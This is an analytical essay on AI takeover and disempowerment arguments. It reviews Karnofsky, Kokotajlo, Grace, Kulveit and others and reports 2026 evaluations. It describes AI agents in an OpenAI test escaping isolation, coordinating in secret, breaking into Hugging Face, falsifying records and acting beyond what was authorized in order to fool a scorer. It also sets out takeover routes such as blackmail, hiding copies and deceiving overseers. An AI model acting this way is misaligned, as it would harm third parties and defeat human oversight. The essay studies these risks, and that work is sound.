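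The number of copies matters only if they work together, which Karnofsky stipulates. He asks the reader to imagine that people keep designing AI systems that join forces to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reasons for another occasion. He gives a similar answer to the objection that rival companies and governments would all have AI and so keep each other in check. If the AI systems are willing to coordinate against people, he argues, what matters is the total strength of AI against the total strength of humanity. That is correct, but the argument depends mostly on whether they would be willing. Copies of one system might well share goals because they had the same training. Systems from competing companies would have less in common, and some of them might warn people about the plan.

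People could also switch off the computers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but he expects a large population of them to find somewhere safe. They might pay or blackmail human allies to rent computers for them, or fake evidence of useful work while using a company's machines for their own purposes. From such a base they could earn money and develop weapons until attacking them became too dangerous, as even small countries can deter attack today. He offers these as examples. Each step is plausible on its own, and people already do most of these things, but a plot with hundreds of millions of participants would have to stay hidden for a long time.

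| Account | What the AI must have | Must it be superintelligent? | Must it have aims of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | Enough power to beat all rivals combined | No, though Bostrom expects superintelligence to provide the power | No, since it could serve its owner's aims |
| Prepotent AI | Effects as large as humanity's, which nobody can stop | No | No |
| Carlsmith's systems | Superiority at some tasks that bring power, with planning and strategic awareness | No | Yes, at least objectives that it plans for |
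| Many copies | Roughly human ability, in numbers comparable with humanity | No | Yes, and the copies must share them |

### The test of the conquistadors

In the early 16th century, small groups of Europeans conquered much larger populations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks these conquests show that a takeover requires less power than people suppose. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he objects to a simplistic model of military takeovers in which the attacker must be stronger than everyone else put together.

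Kokotajlo uses three cases. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could control the ocean's trade. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital had. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers and faced opponents with similar technology. Spain and Portugal sent reinforcements, but nothing close to their full strength.

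Steel armour, horses and gunpowder helped the Spaniards, but Kokotajlo does not think they were enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He thinks the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from experience. Pizarro copied Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports along the African coast. The conquerors' opponents had never dealt with anyone like them. The Incas, for example, did not expect Pizarro to kidnap their emperor.

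Local allies did most of the fighting. According to Kokotajlo, they made up 98% of Cortés's army while he was still at war with the Aztecs. The example is therefore evidence that a tiny force can conquer an empire by exploiting existing divisions and leading one part of the population against another, not that it can overpower an empire by itself. Kokotajlo accordingly suggests picturing an AI takeover as a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, and by the end its advisers are in charge.

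The usual objection is that smallpox and other diseases from Europe were mainly responsible for the conquests. Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help Afonso. He also argues that even if disease had reduced the American empires' strength by 90%, Cortés would still have been heavily outnumbered. Using the figure of one to a thousand, the odds would have improved to one to a hundred. But an empire that loses nine-tenths of its people may lose far more than nine-tenths of its strength, because its armies lose their commanders and its cities lose the people who feed them. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three histories of the period. Some of his readers also think he underrates the technology. Small groups of horsemen routed thousands of Inca soldiers who had never fought cavalry, and the Incas won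 more battles once they were used to horses.

The analogy with Cortés leaves out several advantages people would have. At least at first, they would own the computers and electricity an AI runs on, and could switch them off. People also build AI systems and can study them before releasing them, while the Aztecs knew nothing of Cortés until he arrived. Cortés had allies who hated the Aztecs and expected to benefit from their defeat. An AI would need to find people with similar motives, although the world has plenty of bitter rivalries. The AI would also have advantages that Cortés lacked. It could copy itself, whereas every Spanish soldier had to cross an ocean, and it would have read a great deal about its opponents.

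These conquests show that an attacker does not have to start out stronger than all its opponents combined, because opponents do not always combine. They are much weaker evidence about how often such attempts succeed. In response to the charge of picking convenient examples, Kokotajlo says that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that all three conquests came from one small region within a few decades. But that closeness also makes them a single episode in some respects, since the conquerors learned from each other and shared the same advantages.

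### Whether intelligence is an overwhelming advantage

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that greater intelligence would be enough to overpower humanity. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the world. Bob's power comes from knowledge and institutions built by millions of other people, and hardly at all from his own intelligence. Grace concludes that people are wrong to picture one somewhat superhuman AI inventing better weapons than human society can. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century.

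Grace suspects that an AI would draw on this shared knowledge even better than people do. But what Bob can do also depends on society letting him own property, earn wages, vote and sign contracts. People may refuse to let AI do any of these things, and if its earnings go to its owners, its work will not make it richer. Employers will also hesitate to give important jobs to a system whose goals they cannot verify.

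Grace looks for evidence that intelligence outweighs other advantages and finds little. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule over them. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Grace uses chess to argue that human ability varies widely enough for such comparisons between people to be informative. The best players are about 2,000 points above the worst on the Elo rating scale, a gap that may be as large as the one between amateurs and someone who moves pieces at random.

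The chess figures can also support the opposite conclusion. On the Elo scale, a player who is d points stronger than an opponent should score on average 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, with one point for a win and half for a draw. For a difference of 2,000 this comes to 0.99999, so the weaker player can expect about one point in 100,000 games. Differences in skill among humans are therefore enough to decide a contest almost every time, if both sides start with equal pieces and play by the same rules. Grace's evidence about income suggests that ordinary life is different, since people start with very unequal resources and are seldom trying to defeat each other. Her argument is strongest while AI has few resources of its own, and it weakens as people give AI more.

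Grace also points out that AI agents would compete with people who have better tools than people have now. An AI agent making pictures in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist using the image generators already on sale. If people always have tools that match the abilities of AI agents, the agents may never get far ahead. She sees three ways they might: an equivalent tool may be impossible to build, an agent can fit each part of a job to the final goal, and an agent can use its own abilities more smoothly than a person can use a tool. She thinks smoothness matters mainly for quick tasks, since someone making a large investment, for example, has time to use a calculator.

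This is a good reason to expect a smaller difference between AI and humanity than a comparison with unaided people would suggest, provided that people have enough time to use their tools and can trust them. Grace herself expects agents to have a substantial advantage where a strategic situation changes quickly, as it might in a cyberattack. Karnofsky imagines the AI systems that people turn to for help taking the other side, in which case better tools would make people more vulnerable.

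Grace also says that in some fields there may be little room to outperform people. No machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, for example. But she makes an exception for contests where an AI could keep winning as long as it stayed ahead of its opponents, even if each further improvement brought only a small gain. A struggle for control would be such a contest.

Much of this argument concerns one AI or a few, and it changes when there are many. Grace says that AI with no more total thinking power than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while AI with as much as a million human civilizations probably could. The several hundred million copies in Karnofsky's estimate fall between the two, and they would form a society that could build up and share knowledge as people do. Grace adds that only the thinking AI systems devote to gaining power counts, and most of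 them would be busy with the jobs people had given them. If 320 million copies could divert 1% of their effort without anyone noticing, they would have the equivalent of 3.2 million people working on a takeover, which is more than thirty times the workforce of the Manhattan Project, though they would lack its factories.

Grace also doubts the argument because corporations pursue goals, seek power and can do things far beyond any individual, yet people mostly keep them under control. She recognizes that this may be because corporations consist of people, who can refuse to go along with something monstrous. Hundreds of millions of copies of an AI might include none that would refuse. Grace thinks the uncertainty in the argument makes existential risk a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

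### The checkpoints before extinction

A superintelligent AI would also have to be able to sustain itself without people before it could kill them and survive. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), observe that AI depends on people for everything it needs, from mining and shipping metals to making chips, building power stations and laying cables. They argue that an intelligent system would recognize this and protect humanity, just as people should protect the plants that make their oxygen. It could regard people as superfluous only in a fully automated economy, which would take a long time to build, partly because robotics advances more slowly than software. Every major step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and intervene.

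Richards and colleagues apply similar reasoning to weapons, arguing that an AI cannot hunt people down unless someone gives it weapons of mass destruction, which governments can decline to do. They also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Their example is the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. This is less reassuring than they intend, because it suggests that AI might not need superior intelligence to cause an extinction.

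In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the research organization RAND examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. It concluded that killing everyone by any of these means would be immensely difficult, but it could not rule it out. An AI would need to aim for extinction, gain control of the physical systems involved, deceive people or win their help for long enough, and keep itself running once nobody was left to maintain it. Together, these requirements are much more demanding than anything in Carlsmith's definition, and they make it hard to believe that a newly built system would suddenly cause extinction.

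Neither argument rules out disempowerment. A farmer depends on his cattle and keeps them alive, but the cattle are not in charge. An AI that needed miners and engineers would have a reason to keep them working, but it would not need all eight billion people. So while AI still depends on human labour, humanity could be safe from extinction but have already lost control.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates the case for checkpoints as a formal argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it have access to terrible weapons, and lose the ability to shut it down. On this argument, people can prevent the catastrophe because they could intervene at any of these points. Swoboda and colleagues reply that all but one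 of these checkpoints come after the superintelligence exists, when it would be too late. From Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, they infer that such a system could make money on the financial markets, manipulate public opinion, and get weapons by hacking even if nobody gave it access. It would foresee any attempt to shut it down, and would hide copies of itself in many places. It might also make itself so essential to power grids and banks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

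This reply partly assumes the disputed power. Bostrom's definition compares how well an AI and people think, and Richards and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that the AI would think better. They deny that this would be enough to overcome its dependence on people and its lack of access to weapons. To answer them, Swoboda and colleagues need to show that the methods they list would work against people trying to stop the AI, but they mostly infer this from the definition. Some of the methods don't need great power, since human criminals already steal money and break into networks. Seizing weapons that aren't connected to any network would be much harder. Nothing on the list replaces the miners and chipmakers, so an AI that succeeded at all of it would still have to pay or force people to keep working. Swoboda and colleagues take existential risk to mean mainly extinction, but their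 reply is more convincing as an account of disempowerment.

The remaining checkpoint is the decision to build a superintelligence, and Swoboda and colleagues' answer about it does not depend on how powerful the system would be. People could stop there only if they recognized the danger and agreed not to build it. The researchers point out that AI systems have developed abilities their makers did not predict, that methods for explaining how a system works can produce plausible but misleading explanations, and that companies competing for profit have reasons to play down the risks. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, none of the leading laboratories joined it. People would face the same difficulty at the milestones on the way to an automated economy. A company might automate a mine, a port or a chip factory to save money, and each time the people in charge could reasonably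 say that this step alone put nobody in danger.

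## What tests and incidents show about systems short of superintelligence

Researchers can already test the AI systems of 2026, which nobody calls all-powerful, for several of the abilities that Critch, Krueger and Karnofsky consider dangerous. That year, researchers published results on AI systems breaking into computer networks, working together in large numbers and persuading people, and on how much AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory.

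### Breaking into computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

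A month later, The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, the difference between the versions could easily be due to chance. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

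These simulations were easier than real attacks. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. No security staff tried to stop it, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions another objection, that GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of cybersecurity tests, so Anthropic may have exaggerated how unusual its model is. That would also mean the ability is more widespread.

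In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company's systems without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, in which each agent has to exploit one specified weakness in a program. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that agents got online anyway and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained administrator-level access to part of those systems and downloaded four private collections of code. This goes further than AISI's simulation because Hugging Face had people who could notice the intruders and respond.

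The agents were not superintelligent. Most were copies of an internal research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells to the public. But models of similar scale can differ in ability, and OpenAI also calls the research model highly capable.

alont expects a superintelligence to get past human oversight by deception, but at OpenAI oversight failed for more ordinary reasons. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents taking the test, but they advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a shared internal service. They took it offline, made repairs and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did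 not yet understand the significance of the messages agents were sending each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### Working together in large numbers

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them separate. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' behaviour.

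ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and the trouble began when agents given these tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for answers to the test. A month later, METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. The agents expected the scorer to read the records of their work and disqualify cheats. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up any such check.

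The agents divided the work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents METR picked at random had received work that originated with it. The agents developed code words to avoid interfering with each other. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. METR believes that together they achieved things no single agent of similar ability could have. They also argued, duplicated work and made confident predictions that were wrong. METR never saw them find the general method of cheating they were looking for.

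Karnofsky assumes that the hundreds of millions of copies in his argument would cooperate. The incident makes this more plausible, since hundreds of agents organized themselves to pursue something their developer did not want. However, nearly all of them were copies of one model, and the rest came from the same company, so the incident provides little evidence about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of the behaviour. The agents were also trying to pass a test, which is very different from trying to overthrow humanity.

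The incident also bears on the instrumental convergence thesis. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. The AI labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 66 as more broadly interested in obtaining login details or shared computing resources. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. If they are roughly right, many agents sought access to other people's systems because it might be useful for a goal that had nothing to do with power. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond what OpenAI had authorized, but recognizing this very rarely stopped them.

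METR's findings have unusual weaknesses. Three people had six days to investigate and could not read all the records of the agents' work, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR cannot rule out that its analysis was misleading. OpenAI also limited the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the text notes every important removal. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse.

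### Persuading people

Critch and Krueger worry that a socially skilled AI might manipulate whole nations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested a much more modest form of this ability. Their four experiments, which AISI funded, involved 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The table shows how many more points AI moved opinion than each group of human persuaders did.

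| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for two four-hour sessions in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it.

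The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The more factual claims a persuader made, the more people's opinions changed, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. So an AI does not need a superhuman understanding of people to persuade them better than experts, at least in writing.

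In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The sums involved were very small.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also could not detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. A shift of two points could decide a close election if an AI reached enough voters, but few people will talk to a stranger for 14 minutes unless they are paid.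 A shift of that size is also far from enough to make a nation surrender its resources. Repeated conversations might have a larger or more lasting effect, but the experiments did not test this.

### Helping beginners in a biology laboratory

An AI can hack and persuade using only a computer, but making a pathogen takes laboratory work. An AI without robots would need people to do that work, and Ball expects unwritten practical knowledge to be an obstacle. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models could help people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 153 people to use either only the internet or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that represent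 the stages of producing a virus.

The main measure was success at all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models managed this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 40% of the people with models and 19% of those with only the internet to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

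A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that language models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have been anything from a slight hindrance to a considerable help. People who had them also tended to get through more of the steps in each task, even when they did not finish. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos can show manual techniques.

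The results partly support Ball's argument. The models already did very well on written biology tests, yet few of the people who used them could complete the practical work. But some practical knowledge is evidently easier to pick up than experts assume. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult without a teacher, yet 55% of the internet group and 69% of the group with language models managed it.

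More capable models have appeared since the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also involved beginners, whereas an AI could look for trained biologists to help it. But the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials themselves, advantages that a real plotter might lack.

### From a breached network to a lasting loss of control

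Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems on 13 July, but most of them had already stopped. A large share, including all the main coordinators, had ended at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their stolen access no longer worked, and either waited or told the others. Agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July. It then contained the agents, and it has since deactivated the research model. People lost control of some important systems for several days and then regained it, so this was not disempowerment.

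Several early steps towards disempowerment have now occurred outside a simulation. AI agents have broken into a working company, cooperated in the hundreds without permission, and continued while the people responsible failed to recognize the danger. They have also begun to falsify evidence. METR found that agents had inserted false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, although the trials were small and the agents said they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. AI has also outperformed expert persuaders, but only in experiments where researchers told it to persuade.

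The later steps are missing from this evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no safe base of the kind Karnofsky describes, since they ran on OpenAI's computers and could not keep their access once people acted. None of the four studies and incidents shows an AI maintaining its own hardware, controlling the factories and power stations it would need, making a dangerous pathogen, or gaining lasting authority over important decisions. An AI might not have to seize that authority, because people could hand it over.

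## Catastrophe without a takeover by one superior system

Humanity could lose control over its future without any AI defeating it. People might gradually give up their influence because each step looked profitable or convenient, or AI could weaken so many institutions that they eventually collapsed together. A few people could also use obedient AI to take power from everyone else. The table lists five versions of the case that rely on other premises instead of a superior system, and none of them requires superintelligence or a fast takeoff.

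| Version | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | AI that can compete with people in nearly every role, and competition that punishes anyone who holds back | Misaligned AI, or anyone planning the outcome |
| Accumulating disruptions | Harm from AI in many connected institutions, and too little capacity to repair it | Any single AI that threatens humanity |
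| Success on the wrong measures | AI that gets better at meeting targets than people are at checking what the targets hide | AI that seeks power |
| Influence-seeking systems | Misaligned AI throughout society that people cannot detect or replace | One dominant system, or a plot agreed in advance |
| Seizure of power by a few people | Obedient AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials | Misaligned AI |

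### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, begin by observing that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. They give two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to do the work, so they cannot neglect people too badly without harming themselves. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second reason matters more, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people's work.

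In the American economy, consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Customers can buy coffee because they have earned money, and because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn some too. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. AI might eventually do nearly all mental work better or more cheaply than people, which would leave them few other jobs to move to. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose business to firms that did not. Wages would dwindle, and strikes and boycotts would lose their force.

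Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer but control a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose people direct all 100 units of an economy's output. If output grows to 1,000 units and people direct only 200, they have twice as much as before, but AI systems direct the other 800. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues cite an extreme case from Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which automated companies can deal with each other more quickly than with people, and eventually form a closed loop that needs no human workers or customers.

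Culture has similarly depended on people. An ideology could spread only through human followers, so one that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI that writes, recommends and reads material could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless example in Sydney, a volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of instructions could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of mostly critical notes from August 2025, accepts the general point that cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and would no longer have to if AI made human labour obsolete.

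Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have educated their citizens and granted them rights partly because states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI to run its police would be in much the same position. It could also predict protests and shut them down before they had any effect.

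These systems may fail to correct each other. For example, if the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them, so Kulveit and colleagues say this would only move the problem from the economy to politics. Companies that profited from replacing people could also spend some of the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. All of this could happen without a power-seeking AI. Companies, governments and individuals would be following their own incentives, and each AI might be doing exactly what its user asked.

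The argument requires less capability from any single AI than a takeover does, but it requires AI systems together to be able to replace people in nearly all important work. If people remained essential in even a few important jobs, such as repairing power stations, they could still stop work and demand concessions. Anyone who doubts that AI will ever compete with people across nearly all work therefore has a reason to doubt this version too.

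### Whether people would notice and turn back

A slow process gives people time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why society could not deal with the problems as they emerged. It contrasts them with an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup, which might not become obvious until it was too late to act.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that some people will notice humans losing influence, but that anyone who holds back on using AI will lose out to those who do not. A country that limited AI to preserve its citizens' influence could end up weaker than countries where citizens had lost theirs. In their simplified model, wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete, so a government that waited for wages to fall would have little time left to act. The model is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows that rising incomes would not prove that people were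 keeping their economic power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although conflict and organized resistance have often changed how people use a technology. He also points out that people act on what they expect. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and even a sound bank fails. Similarly, fear of AI could set off a political reaction long before AI had replaced most workers.

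This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider regulation, redistribution and cultural change, and think intervention is still possible. But they mostly show how such measures could fail, not that they would. Their example of the tobacco industry is also evidence that regulation can work, because many governments eventually restricted smoking, though those governments depended on their citizens and future ones might not. Jedlička thinks the struggle over AI could itself cause some of the worst disruption, and he does not conclude that resistance would make the future safe.

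*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. It adds that aligned AI might even increase people's effective control, and that refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by contrast, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to voluntarily give AI more and more power until it controls the future, even if developers learn to align each AI with its user and its maker. He doubts that humanity would survive for long afterwards.

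Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. An AI can serve its user faithfully while many such systems together produce a result that no user wants. For example, a hundred shipping companies might each have an honest AI adviser. Every adviser might say that people would be better off if all the companies kept human managers, but that any company that did so alone would go bankrupt. Good advice would not remove this dilemma, but the advisers could help the companies negotiate an agreement and check that everyone kept to it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. Aligned AI would therefore make a recovery easier, provided that people still had institutions capable of acting on its advice.

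Even a large loss of influence would not be existential if people could later regain it, perhaps by using the property and votes they still had. But owning property does not guarantee keeping power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, although in that case the power passed to other people. A better argument that the loss would be permanent is that people who had lost their economic and military importance could no longer strike, withhold taxes or revolt, which is how earlier populations often won or regained their rights. This argument is strong once AI has replaced people almost everywhere but much weaker before then, so people's chance of regaining influence depends heavily on how early they act.

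Kulveit and colleagues think that permanent disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, because keeping humanity alive takes resources that would be in demand elsewhere in the economy. They quote a 2024 essay in which Critch put an additional 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control of the Earth to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, through pollution, resource depletion or war. That figure is one researcher's estimate, and the outcome requires further steps beyond disempowerment.

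### Small disruptions that lead to a collapse

In gradual disempowerment, the economy can keep growing and institutions can keep working while people lose influence over them. A slow catastrophe can also end with institutions breaking down. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risks, in which AI causes a sudden, large-scale disaster, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas makes little difference but the total can be dangerous.

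In her example, set in 2040, convincing fake videos and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens, and governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

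Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts disrupt essential services and crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too suspicious of each other to cooperate in restoring order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail in the unfamiliar conditions. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organize a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

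Nobody in this story plans the collapse, although somebody plans the cyberattack. The story depends on failures spreading between connected institutions and on damage building up faster than people can repair it. It still assumes fairly capable AI, since the systems of 2040 handle much of their own maintenance and development.

An obvious objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilization, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread around the world, but economies and supply chains also recovered from it. Her scenario explains why a collapse might be global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that survivors would not need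 to restore today's institutions or technologies, only enough capacity for a viable human future. By that standard, "existential" is too strong a word for what the scenario establishes. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker reading, in which small disruptions add up to a catastrophe that is not existential, and this is much easier to defend.

She also considers the objection that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions. She answers that the complexity makes the account more realistic, and that researchers could look for warning signs and thresholds. But a realistic account can still be hard to test, and she acknowledges that hers needs simulations and further work to validate it. It already gives people who worry about surveillance or disinformation a reason to study some of the same problems as people who worry about extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling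 for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also treats gradual loss of control as the work of many agents, with no single defining event. It places much of the remedy outside AI laboratories. Society would have to manage how it adopts AI and make sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

### Two ways of losing control through training

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes two failures that could occur if developers don't find a way to make AI try to do what people intend. He doubts that catastrophe will instead come from a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise.

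The first arises because it is easier to train AI to improve something measurable than to give people what they really want. Suppose a city uses AI to reduce crime and judges it by the number of reported crimes. The AI could lower that number by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from reporting it. At first, officials would notice and choose a better measure. As institutions grew more complicated, people would need AI to find and repair such faults, and would have to judge its repairs by further measures. Citizens might sense that something was wrong while the official figures, including those for prosperity, kept improving. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

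The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to fool an automatic scorer, according to METR. This is a small example of the underlying problem. Investigators could work out the agents' aim because they understood the task and could compare it with what the agents had done. In Christiano's scenario, people gradually lose the ability to make that comparison.

This failure does not require power-seeking AI, and it leaves people alive and, for a while, richer. Christiano concedes that people could reasonably dispute whether the purposes AI ended up serving were much worse than those of company shareholders or corrupt officials. He imagines humanity's descendants spreading through the stars, with present human values as only one influence among many. Permanently losing that much influence would be disempowerment, but it might not meet Cappelen and colleagues' stricter definition of destruction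 if people kept enough personal freedom.

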